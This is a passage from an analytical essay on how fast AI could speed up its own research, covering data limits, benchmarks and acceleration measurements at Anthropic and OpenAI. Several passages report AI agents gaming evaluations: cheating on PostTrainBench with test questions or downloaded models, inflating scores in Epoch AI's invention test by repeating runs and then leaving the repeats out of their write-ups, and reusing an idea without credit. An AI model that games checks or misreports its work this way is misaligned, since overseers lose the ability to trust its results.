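Davidson expects AI to overcome this problem fairly quickly. In his conversation with Transformer, he argued that it is possible to learn from far less data than current AI needs, because people do it. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while Waymo's driverless cars needed vastly more practice. If AI found a learning method that worked across many digital tasks, it might need only a little real-world data to confirm that the method worked elsewhere. AI researchers could look for such a method themselves, since they can measure its performance.

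Tom Reed, a former researcher at the policy institute GovAI, thinks the shortage of data would slow the loop even earlier. AI research requires people who can choose good experiments, coordinate dozens of projects and run enormous computer clusters. Much of what they know has never been recorded, so a better learning method can't extract it. Reed imagines that every employee at the chipmaker TSMC wears a camera and explains their work aloud. He suspects that AI developers would need months of such recordings to begin, that the first attempt would fail, and that learning to use the new kind of data would take longer still. He expects delays like these to stretch a takeoff by several years.

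The current market for training data gives Reed some support. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds training environments for several frontier companies. One of its projects, which teaches models to resist hidden malicious instructions, requires people who are very good at attacking AI systems, and few are available to hire. McIntyre warned that companies that try to expand too quickly will "just produce slop". But his experience is from a time when people still design most of the environments. If AI became as good at designing them as the scarce experts, the shortage would ease, but only in the fields that AI had already mastered.

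Driverless cars are a more worrying precedent for Davidson's side. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare them with AlphaZero, because both improve by repeated practice. AlphaZero could play millions of games against itself without hurting anyone. A car has to practise on real roads, where mistakes can kill people, so development took decades rather than hours. A good simulator would help, but to write a realistic simulation of a hospital or a building site, an AI must already understand the place well, and for that it needs the data it lacks.

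Sutton and Javed go further, calling synthetic data "a big mistake" in their conversation with Sequoia Capital. They believe the world is so much more complex than any simulator or AI that an AI will always have to correct its approximations through its own experience. In 虎嗅网's *田渊栋加盟RSI实验室* (2026), Yuandong Tian, a former research director at Meta, discusses Ineffable Intelligence, a company that hopes to train AI by reinforcement learning alone. He thinks the lack of a pretrained language model limits how far this approach can go. The two views are compatible if AI needs both human text to start from and real experience to go beyond it. The ceiling would then be higher than text alone allows, but AI would approach it only as fast as it could gain real-world experience.

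AI would also have to keep what it learned. O'Neill reported that models start to lose older abilities after hundreds of small updates, at least with two common training methods. Reinforcement learning changes the model less, so it does less damage but also adds little new knowledge. Millidge said that a model trained indefinitely from the same starting point eventually stops improving, which is why companies keep training new ones from scratch. Until someone solves this problem, even an AI with plenty of experience would have to wait for the next large training run to benefit fully from that experience.

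The height of this ceiling depends mostly on how well skills transfer from tasks a computer can check to tasks it can't. According to Schulman, such transfer does happen, although nobody had a strong reason to expect it and researchers find it hard to predict. Millidge described a future in which transfer stays weak, and AI becomes extremely good at anything people turn into a test but doesn't change the world very much because the tests differ from reality. He thought this unlikely because reinforcement learning already produces some broader skills.

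Schulman and O'Neill disagree about how hard AI research is to automate. Schulman considers it relatively easy for AI because so much of it is code and mathematics. He expects AI to make AI researchers ten times as productive within two years, and to surpass top human experts at all computer-based intellectual work in three to four years. O'Neill thinks the tenfold gain alone will take five to ten years, and that automating AI research is roughly equivalent to building superintelligence. He thinks both require AI that keeps learning and can make sense of very large amounts of information.

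If Schulman is right, AI might take over AI research while it is still weak in other fields, and the takeoff would last until it caught up in them. O'Neill's view implies a later takeoff that could be short, because AI would already have most of those other abilities when it began. Millidge expects superintelligence in about five years, but he expects AI to learn some fields even later. He thinks it could learn them in principle but that nobody will bother to assign the compute.

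### What more intelligence could achieve

An AI might be far more intelligent than any person and still not be able to do much more. Yudkowsky studied this possibility in his 2013 paper "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics". He asked how much thinking ability a mind gains when it uses its thinking to improve itself. He called this gain the returns on cognitive reinvestment.

Yudkowsky drew part of his evidence from human evolution. Our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over a few million years, although brain tissue uses a lot of energy and large heads make birth dangerous. If each increase in intelligence had been worth much less than the one before, natural selection should have stopped favouring larger brains. He inferred that the returns to greater intelligence had not fallen steeply on the way to human intelligence, but he treated the returns for AI as an open problem.

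Evolution is an imperfect guide to how far AI could improve. Our ancestors may have needed bigger brains mainly to compete with other people who also had bigger brains. In that case, each increase helped the individual even if it did little for the group's control over nature. The evidence also covers intelligence only up to human level, where a takeoff would begin.

In a 2017 essay, François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, denied that an intelligence explosion was plausible. *Is recursive self-improvement possible?* summarises him as claiming that self-improving systems can't achieve exponential progress in practice. Chollet argued that intelligence always depends on a body, a culture and a set of problems, and that a brilliant mind in a poor environment achieves little. He noted that people with exceptionally high IQs rarely transform the world. In his view, most human ability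 lies in civilisation's books, tools and institutions, which no individual could rebuild alone.

Chollet also used science as an example of a system that already improves itself. Scientists invent instruments and computers that help later scientists, and their number has grown enormously, yet he judged that science advances at a roughly steady pace. He attributed this to difficulties that grow with a field, such as coordinating more people and learning everything already known.

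The example of science is good evidence that ideas get harder to find, but it is little evidence about whether r is above 1, because more efficient AI software enlarges the AI workforce, while a discovery in physics does not produce more physicists the next month. Chollet's point about gifted people is also less persuasive for AI than it seems. Even the smartest person has only one body and one working life, but a company could run a million copies of its best AI researcher and give them all the same books and tools.

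His point about the environment is harder to dismiss, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, accepts a version of it. In his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Amodei proposed asking how much more someone could achieve at a task by being smarter, which he called the "marginal returns to intelligence". He listed several limits on these returns. Cells and machines can only work so fast, some of the data needed don't exist, and some systems are too chaotic to predict. People and laws can forbid an experiment, and nobody can break the laws of physics.

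Amodei still predicted that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. He imagined AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running in millions of copies. For work to go ten times as fast, the steps that can't be hurried must make up no more than a tenth of the time the work takes now. Amodei thought AI would gradually get around many obstacles, for example by inventing better experiments. This may be difficult in an example from Transformer, where an AI might have to wait 60 years to find out which medicines slow ageing. It could wait much less if it discovered a measurable early sign of slower ageing, but someone would first have to confirm that the sign was reliable.

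His colleague Nicholas Marwell is more optimistic. He believes each additional unit of intelligence may create exponentially more economic value than the last, as 虎嗅网 reported in *Anthropic核心技术负责人称蒸馏会毁掉前沿研发，中美AI竞赛不会单边暂停* (2026). He says AI that completes a line of code is now worth almost nothing, AI that does whole software projects is worth much more, and AI that cured diseases would be worth even more.

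Marwell's claim is about value and Amodei's is about speed, so both can be correct. A cure for a common cancer would be worth a fortune even if the trials took five years. But the best AI is expensive partly because it is scarce. An ability becomes cheap once several companies can offer it, as line completion did, though it stays just as useful. Revenue is therefore a poor measure of what added intelligence can accomplish. Marwell's company also has reason to favour his view, because it has committed at least $518 billion to future computing and infrastructure.

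James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas question the idea of a single superintelligent mind in "Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion" (*Science*, 2026). They argue that intelligence has always grown through social organisation, and expect the next explosion to come from large and varied groups of people and AI agents working together. They also see a social element inside individual models, some of which reason by simulating a debate between points of view.

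Their argument has more bearing on the form an intelligence explosion would probably take than on how high it could go. If progress depends on institutions that include people, it can't go much faster than people can read, decide and agree. But AI agents could form their own societies, with specialists, critics and division of labour, that run at machine speed. How well these would work depends partly on whether large AI workforces can coordinate, a question Trammell raises.

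The limits that Chollet and Amodei describe are strongest in medicine, construction and politics. They are much weaker in AI research, where most experiments run on computers and don't require waiting for patients to recover. AI could therefore become far better than people at designing AI, and at other work done on computers, years before it had much effect on how long people live.

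## Tests of how well AI does AI research

Before AI can become far better than people at designing AI, it has to do nearly all the work of AI research. That work includes running experiments, but it also takes research taste, the skill of choosing which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. If people still have to supply the taste, they will limit how fast research can go. Public tests matter because companies keep much of their evidence secret. Anthropic, for example, redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative when writing its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

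### The length of tasks that AI can complete

To calculate an AI's time horizon, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50 percent time horizon is the human time at which the agent's predicted chance of success is 50 percent.

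A two-hour horizon means that an AI succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. Their success rate also varies between tasks of similar length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it solved about a third every time, failed about a third every time and had mixed results on the rest.

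*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. It put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about 50 minutes and found that the longest horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR enlarged its task set and estimated that the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports a later METR estimate of about 129 days since 2023. It also reports that METR measured a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

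Forecasts depend heavily on the doubling time. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, nearly four doublings above 12 hours. AI's horizon would reach that length in about 11 months if it doubled every 89 days, in 16 months if it doubled every 129 days, and in 27 months at the original rate. Chan and colleagues mention tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long AI research projects by mid-2028.

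METR's time horizon trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the LessWrong writer ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If METR had hired stronger people for the harder tasks, the doubling time might change too, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test this.

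Multiplying task length by the same amount also doesn't always add the same difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult than 2-minute ones. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour ones. By Metavert's figures, the best models moved through most of this easier range during 2024, so part of that year's apparent acceleration may come from the choice of tasks. The easier range can't explain the rise from 50 minutes in early 2025 to 12 hours a year later. That was almost four doublings, or about one every three months, although METR measured the two models on somewhat different sets of tasks.

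The bigger problem is that METR's tasks resemble only part of research. They are self-contained, and a computer can usually score them. METR notes that most months-long projects require people to work together, but none of its tasks do. AI agents also did worse on messier tasks, and even worse when people judged their work as a whole.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the time horizon with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about AI use inside the companies. At 80 percent reliability, horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of this gap probably exists because METR's professionals come to each task with little background, which is why METR likens its two-hour tasks to what a new hire could do in two hours. An employee who knew the project would need less time,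 so the same task would count as shorter inside a company. This difference could plausibly explain a gap of several times, but hardly one as large as 33 times.

METR has also had trouble measuring the newest models. It considers results above 16 hours unreliable when measured with its older tasks, and it reported in June 2026 that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on choices about detection and treatment when scoring the runs.

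### Improving a score that people have chosen

Some tests resemble AI research more closely because the AI has to train another model. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), an agent has ten hours on one high-end chip to raise the benchmark score of a small language model that has had no post-training. The best agent's models averaged 23.2 percent, compared with 51.1 percent for the versions that the models' own developers had post-trained. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or by submitting a finished model they had downloaded.

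Scores have risen quickly. *ImportAI 449* (2026), an issue of Clark's newsletter Import AI, cites a rise from 9.9 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2 percent for Opus 4.6 within about six months. In August 2026, Import AI reported that Locus, a research system from the startup Intology, had reached 44.7 percent and could beat the human baseline with far more compute.

*TrainExplorer* (2026) gives more recent results for one of the small models, Qwen3-4B. The table shows some of the benchmarks.

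| Benchmark | Before post-training | GPT-5.6 Sol's version | Claude Opus 4.8's version | Developer's version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using software tools | 0 | 93.5 | 47.0 | 84.0 |
| School mathematics | 21.1 | 75.0 | 51.5 | 82.2 |
| Competition mathematics | – | 15.0 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| Health questions | 0 | 27.5 | 32.6 | 29.6 |
| Open-ended chat | 0.4 | 13.6 | 37.2 | 49.2 |
| Weighted average of all seven | 4.5 | 36.5 | 30.8 | 44.8 |

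On average, GPT-5.6 Sol closed about four-fifths of the gap between the untrained model and the developer's version. The developer had far more time and compute, but it had to make one model that was good at everything, while the agent could concentrate on a single benchmark. The skill carries over to real work at least sometimes. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol also post-trained OpenAI's smaller Luna model from a rather vague prompt.

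The AI company Prime Intellect gave agents the longer problem of training a small language model to a fixed standard in as few steps as possible. The starting method needed 3,290 steps, and the human record is 2,600. Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 did far better than the other models, which were worse at choosing experiments, running them carefully and interpreting noisy results. But no agent found a fundamentally new method, and the winning changes all resembled published ones.

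The most impressive result comes from AI safety research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. This stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI more capable than themselves. A method's score is the fraction it closes of the gap between the weak model's accuracy and the accuracy the strong model would reach if it learned from correct answers. If those accuracies are 60 and 80 percent, a method that gets the strong model to 75 percent scores 0.75.

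Human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23, according to Claw Times. The agents reached 0.97 and cost about $22 per agent per hour, according to the summary *AI Agents Beat Humans on Weak-to-Strong Research*. Left alone, the agents tended to converge on a few ideas. When the researchers gave each of nine agents a different, loosely worded direction, the agents explored 11 families of methods.

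This is strong evidence that AI can search for better methods without much help, but the comparison favoured the agents. The people were tuning methods from earlier papers, while the agents could look for new ones. The agents could also submit unlimited attempts, and some found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. People still chose the problem and worked out how to score it.

Such results might hold only for the small models used in the tests. In an August 2026 follow-up, Anthropic used automated researchers to look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception. The best method they found beat ideas from experienced researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times as large. Frontier models are far more than 4.5 times as large as the test models, so this is only a first step towards showing that such results carry over to them.

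### Inventing methods and answering open questions

AI has done much worse when it has had to invent something new. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a post-training method. The goal was to match Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method by human researchers in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

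On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's improvement. But the method slowed training, and at similar training times the legitimate part of its gain was only 15 percent of SDPO's. Even that part seems to have come from methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models also exaggerated their results. They repeated almost identical training runs so that a lucky one would look like progress, and their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the score. Sol's write-up left out the repeats, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing. If agents behave like this, people have to check every result, which can become the slowest part of the research.

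Epoch AI then tested newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. They did better but still fell short. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning where the idea came from. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Since these models already knew a good idea but could not make it work as well as its inventors had, a lack of ideas can't fully explain the earlier failures.

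SDPO is a demanding standard because it is a published success. Many human teams with the same budget would also have failed to find anything as good. The test also has only one method to match, so it provides little evidence about how often AI would succeed at other problems.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that gave AI agents no score to improve. The researchers took two questions from unpublished submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, so that the agents could not have memorised the answers or found them online. The agents ran their own studies and wrote papers. The submissions' original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents managed the engineering but struggled with other critical parts of the research, and sometimes violated their instructions. A second model with different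 agent software failed in the same ways.

Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate, and reviewers who have already answered a question may judge a different approach harshly, though they are also the most likely to notice a serious mistake. Less specialised reviewers have been easier to satisfy. An automated pipeline described in *Nature* in March 2026 generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. Chan and colleagues call this an early proof of concept. Workshops usually accept weaker papers than main conferences do, and a paper can pass review without helping anyone build better AI.

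METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tests of judgement. In one of them, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff graded the designs. The staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". The two verdicts are compatible if a design can be acceptable without METR wanting to use it.

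In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the latest, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees.

### Predicting which ideas will work

Researchers can test one part of research taste separately by asking AI to predict the results of experiments it doesn't run. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested whether models could read descriptions of two research ideas and predict which would do better on a set of benchmarks. OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than guessing, even when they could look up related papers. A system the researchers built for the task did better. Chan and colleagues report that, in some situations, AI systems are now better than human experts at predicting which ideas will succeed.

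Later work suggests that AI can learn to predict which research ideas will succeed from records of past research. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) found that small models trained on published results predicted about as well as frontier models, or better. The study covered only research on language processing, and it did not show whether the predictions would help researchers choose what to work on.

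*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) tested whether lessons from past experiments help language models rank new ones. The lessons came from more than 2,600 experimental records, which had taken over 171,000 GPU-hours to produce, and they made the models better at ranking. When an automated research system used the rankings to decide which experiments to run, its best improvement was 15.8 percent larger with lessons from the same kind of research and 11.6 percent larger with lessons from other kinds. Adding the lessons could help more than switching to a different language model.

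If research taste comes largely from experience, AI companies are well placed to automate it, because they have enormous private records of successful and failed experiments. But ranking proposed experiments is easier than thinking of a good one. An AI could also rank ordinary ideas well on average and still miss the rare idea worth more than all the others, which was Participant 17's concern in the interviews by Field and colleagues. A company's records would help least with a completely new approach, since nobody has run the relevant experiments yet.

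### Execution and research taste

The table arranges the main tests by how much the AI had to decide for itself.

| Test | What the AI had to decide | Result |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | How to complete a set task | 12-hour tasks half the time by early 2026 |
| PostTrainBench | How to train a model for a set benchmark | Usually below developers' versions, sometimes above |
| Weak-to-strong training | Which methods to try for a set score | 0.97, against 0.23 for people |
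| Epoch AI's invention test | What new method to invent | At most 15 percent of the human gain |
| Unpublished research questions | Which experiments would answer the question | Original authors rejected both papers |
| METR's evaluation design | What is worth measuring, and how | No design that staff found useful |

The results generally get worse as the AI has to decide more. This fits what researchers told Owen in 2024, that they expected AI to automate engineering before it could generate good ideas. Weak taste is one possible cause, but the later tests are also longer, and people judge the results of the last two, so it is harder for an agent to tell whether it is making progress. AI also still fails at some execution. Some models could not reproduce SDPO, and Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can solve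 in hours or days.

People who expect a fast takeoff can fairly claim that AI already does much of the execution, and that it can outperform people when it has a clear score and cheap experiments. Under those conditions, it can make up for mediocre taste by trying many more ideas. Much of AI research has clear scores, such as the compute needed to reach a given performance. Taste matters more when each experiment is expensive, so this argument is weakest for ideas that can be tested only at large scale. People who expect a fast takeoff can also point out that most of the failures in the table come from outdated models, and that even METR's judgement tests show progress within a year.

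Extrapolating the time horizon to months doesn't show that AI will then do all of AI research. The measure leaves out the choice of what to work on, so it would keep rising even if AI never learned to choose well.

People who expect a gradual takeoff can fairly say that no public test has shown AI reliably inventing methods as good as the best recent human ones, or finishing an open-ended project to an expert's satisfaction. Clark is very confident that AI will keep improving at engineering, but he concedes in Import AI that there is little evidence of it producing major new insights. According to The Decoder, Anthropic says people now make less than 10% of the decisions about research direction, though those may be the most important ones.

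These failures don't show a lasting limit, because the tests of invention and open-ended research cover only a handful of problems. AI also improved quickly, going from guessing which ideas would work to sometimes beating experts in little more than a year.

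## Measurements of research speed inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI can measure whether AI is already speeding up their own research, which public tests can't measure. Their published figures describe two quantities. Labour uplift is how many times more productive AI tools make a researcher or engineer. Acceleration of progress is how many times faster AI models are improving than in an earlier reference period. Takeoff speed depends on acceleration, but most of the companies' figures are for uplift, which is usually larger.

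### From faster coding to faster progress

Suppose a researcher spends 40 percent of her time coding, and AI makes the coding eight times as fast. A project that used to take 100 hours still needs 60 hours of reading, planning and analysis, but only 5 hours of coding. She finishes it in 65 hours, so she works about 1.5 times as fast. Even if the coding took no time, she would work only about 1.7 times as fast.

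An AI company's research speeds up by less than its researchers do, because they also need chips to test their ideas. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, uses a rough model that gives labour a weight of 0.55 and compute a weight of 0.45. In this model, if every researcher at the company works 1.5 times as fast and compute for experiments doesn't change, algorithms improve about 1.27 times as fast.

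Models improve because of better algorithms, but also because companies train each generation with more compute. If algorithms and training compute had each contributed half of past progress, the overall pace would rise by about 13 percent, so an eightfold increase in coding speed would be barely noticeable in the models themselves.

### Anthropic's eightfold rise in code output

Anthropic reports that AI wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company approved in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. That share is a poor measure of speed, because a company could reach 80 percent without speeding up if its engineers spent as long checking AI's code as they used to spend writing their own.

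The volume of code is more informative. In the second quarter of 2026, the average contributor at Anthropic added eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out what this increase implies about labour uplift (Kwa 2026).

In the example of the 65-hour project, each project needs a fixed amount of code, so the researcher produces only 1.5 times as much code as before. That can't explain an eightfold rise in output, so Anthropic's staff must be writing far more code for each hour of other work. If they use their time sensibly, the extra code has some value, perhaps because it lets them run experiments they would once have skipped.

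Kwa therefore treats code and other research work as partial substitutes. In the simplest version, the uplift is the increase in code output raised to the power of the share of time that researchers used to spend coding. Kwa assumes this share was half, so an eightfold increase in code output gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. A share of 40 percent would give about 2.3.

Kwa's results depend more on the assumed share than on how easily code can replace other work. The table shows the results for different values of σ, the measure of substitution used earlier for researchers and chips.

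| σ between code and other work | Coding speed-up per hour | Time now spent coding | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114× | 3.5% | 2.56× |
| 0.5 | 23× | 17% | 2.75× |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.83× |
| 3 | 4.2× | 95% | 3.07× |

If code can't replace other work, coding must have become extremely fast for researchers to produce eight times as much code, and they now have most of their time for other work. If code is a good substitute for other work, a much smaller speed-up is enough, because researchers have moved nearly all their time into coding. The two effects almost cancel out when output rises about sevenfold, so the estimate's stability at eightfold is partly luck. Kwa rules out the top row because Anthropic's researchers surely spend more than 3.5 percent of their time coding.

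The weaker assumption is that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code, and allowing for this lowers the uplift to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In a METR trial from early 2025, ten developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.8 times as long as it needs to be, true output is about 4.4 times what it was and the uplift is close to 2.

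Kwa doubts that longer code explains most of the rise. In late 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code, output per person was 2.5 times the old level. It rose to 5.8 times in early 2026 and eight times soon after, but newer models don't seem to be much wordier than their predecessors.

Researchers may also be producing code that hardly helps. Kwa's colleagues have used AI to write code they would never have written by hand, such as code to chart how a project's tasks depend on one another or to redo a project's entire statistical analysis for a single check. Some people may simply enjoy coding with AI. Developers are also poor judges of how AI affects their own work. In the 2025 trial, they believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower.

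After these corrections, Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5, though others at METR disagree. The estimate leaves out any help AI gives with work other than coding, so it could also be too low. If AI made that other work 1.3 times as fast, the simplest version of the estimate would be an uplift of 3.2.

With Greenblatt's weights, an uplift of 2.5 makes research about 1.7 times as fast, and doubling the speed of research takes an uplift of about 3.5. The 1.7 figure fits Anthropic's statement in April 2026, when it released Mythos Preview, that AI was "well short" of doubling the overall pace of the company's progress.

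### How much work the agents do

In September 2026 Anthropic began publishing figures on how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents them as a way for the public to follow progress inside AI companies. The figures include an automation index based on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level just below full autonomy, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise.

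Claude led about 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). More than 90 percent of the work involved at least close collaboration with AI. None of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

Anthropic built the index by sampling about 15,000 model-development tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorting them into a hierarchy with 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. The rise over six months is too large to be only rating error, but Claude models rating Claude's work could share a bias, so an outside check would help.

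The 26 percent figure would not measure speed even if it were exact. If the 26 percent took no human time and the rest took as long as before, employees would do about 1.35 times as much work. The actual gain could be larger, because AI also helps with most of the rest, or smaller, because supervising AI takes time.

Supervising agents takes a lot of time. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, Anthropic's interactive agents worked six times as many hours as its employees. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention now limits what the agents can achieve, and that staff increasingly build tools to monitor agents instead of reading their output. They also tracked the same employees over time and found that each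 person's output rose as they adopted new AI tools. This is better evidence than a comparison of enthusiasts with everyone else, although people may adopt a tool just when they have a suitable project.

OpenAI's figures have a similar gap between activity and progress. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company has reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's researchers now contribute code faster and run more experiments, but people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise less than these measures because research has many possible bottlenecks.

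The most quoted figure from OpenAI is that its research organisation runs 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, points out that this measures how long agents run, in eight-hour units, not what they discover. An agent that spends a night on a useless experiment raises the figure as much as one that spends the night finding a better training method. In November, OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* post (2026) added an index of its models' capabilities, which is more relevant to takeoff because it measures the results of the research.

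### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR used a capability index of this kind in its assessment of Anthropic, which appeared on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

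The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes unreleased models. METR compared how fast the score had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose before. A ratio of 2 would mean that Anthropic now makes as much progress in one year as it used to make in two.

| Estimate | Pace compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
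| Other reasonable ways to analyse it | 1.1–2.9× |
| Analysis with models from all developers | 1.4× |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2×, though 1.3× or 3× would not surprise it |

The 95 percent interval covers only the statistical uncertainty of one analysis. The range across analyses is wider, and its lower end shows almost no acceleration. METR offers two possible explanations for the drop to 1.4 when it includes other developers. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make its recent gains look exceptional, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The public evidence does not show which explanation is right.

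METR's overall judgement also draws on its most informative evidence. Anthropic redacted most of this evidence, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. The redactions cover important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR says that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than they normally would.

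There are some reasons to be cautious about that judgement. METR acknowledges that it could lose future access to companies if it criticises redactions. One team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. However, METR does not seem to have simply found what it expected. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

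Mowshowitz also explains that the internal models released to staff since Mythos make it hard to argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos and otherwise progressed at the usual rate. Someone who looked only at public models could still argue this, so companies can see an acceleration in their own data months before anyone else can. Adding the internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

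METR guesses that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 percent. If the pace has doubled, then without AI's help it would be about 1.2 times the old pace. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. METR is much less certain of the 80 percent figure than of the acceleration itself, and its main reasons for the figure are redacted.

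AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, so the doubling happened while people were still directing the research. Researchers told METR they had seen "signs of life", which suggested that such contributions could come soon.

### How much faster the researchers must be working

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers far more than twice as productive. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not read the unredacted version, estimates the uplift by working backwards. Her argument in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) has three steps.

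Training compute has not grown faster than before, so all the extra progress must come from better algorithms. If algorithms used to provide half of the progress, they must now improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If they used to provide two-thirds, they must improve two and a half times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and how much of it AI caused.

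Algorithms in turn depend on both labour and experimental compute. If the two matter equally and compute grows at its usual rate, the uplift must be between four and nine, the square of the speed-up in algorithms.

Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. The human workforce still grows at roughly its old rate, so AI has to keep adding more to maintain the new pace. Cotra thinks that, after several months of this, the uplift needed today is perhaps tenfold. She describes it as each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside, which is more valuable than a team of ten people who have to coordinate.

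Cotra's estimate is much higher than Kwa's 2.5, but it includes every kind of help from AI and refers to the autumn, while Kwa counted only help with coding and used data from the spring. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12, close to Cotra's figure, but their reports are weak support because people have misjudged such gains before. Cotra's calculation also assumes that AI caused most of the acceleration, so it can't prove that AI did.

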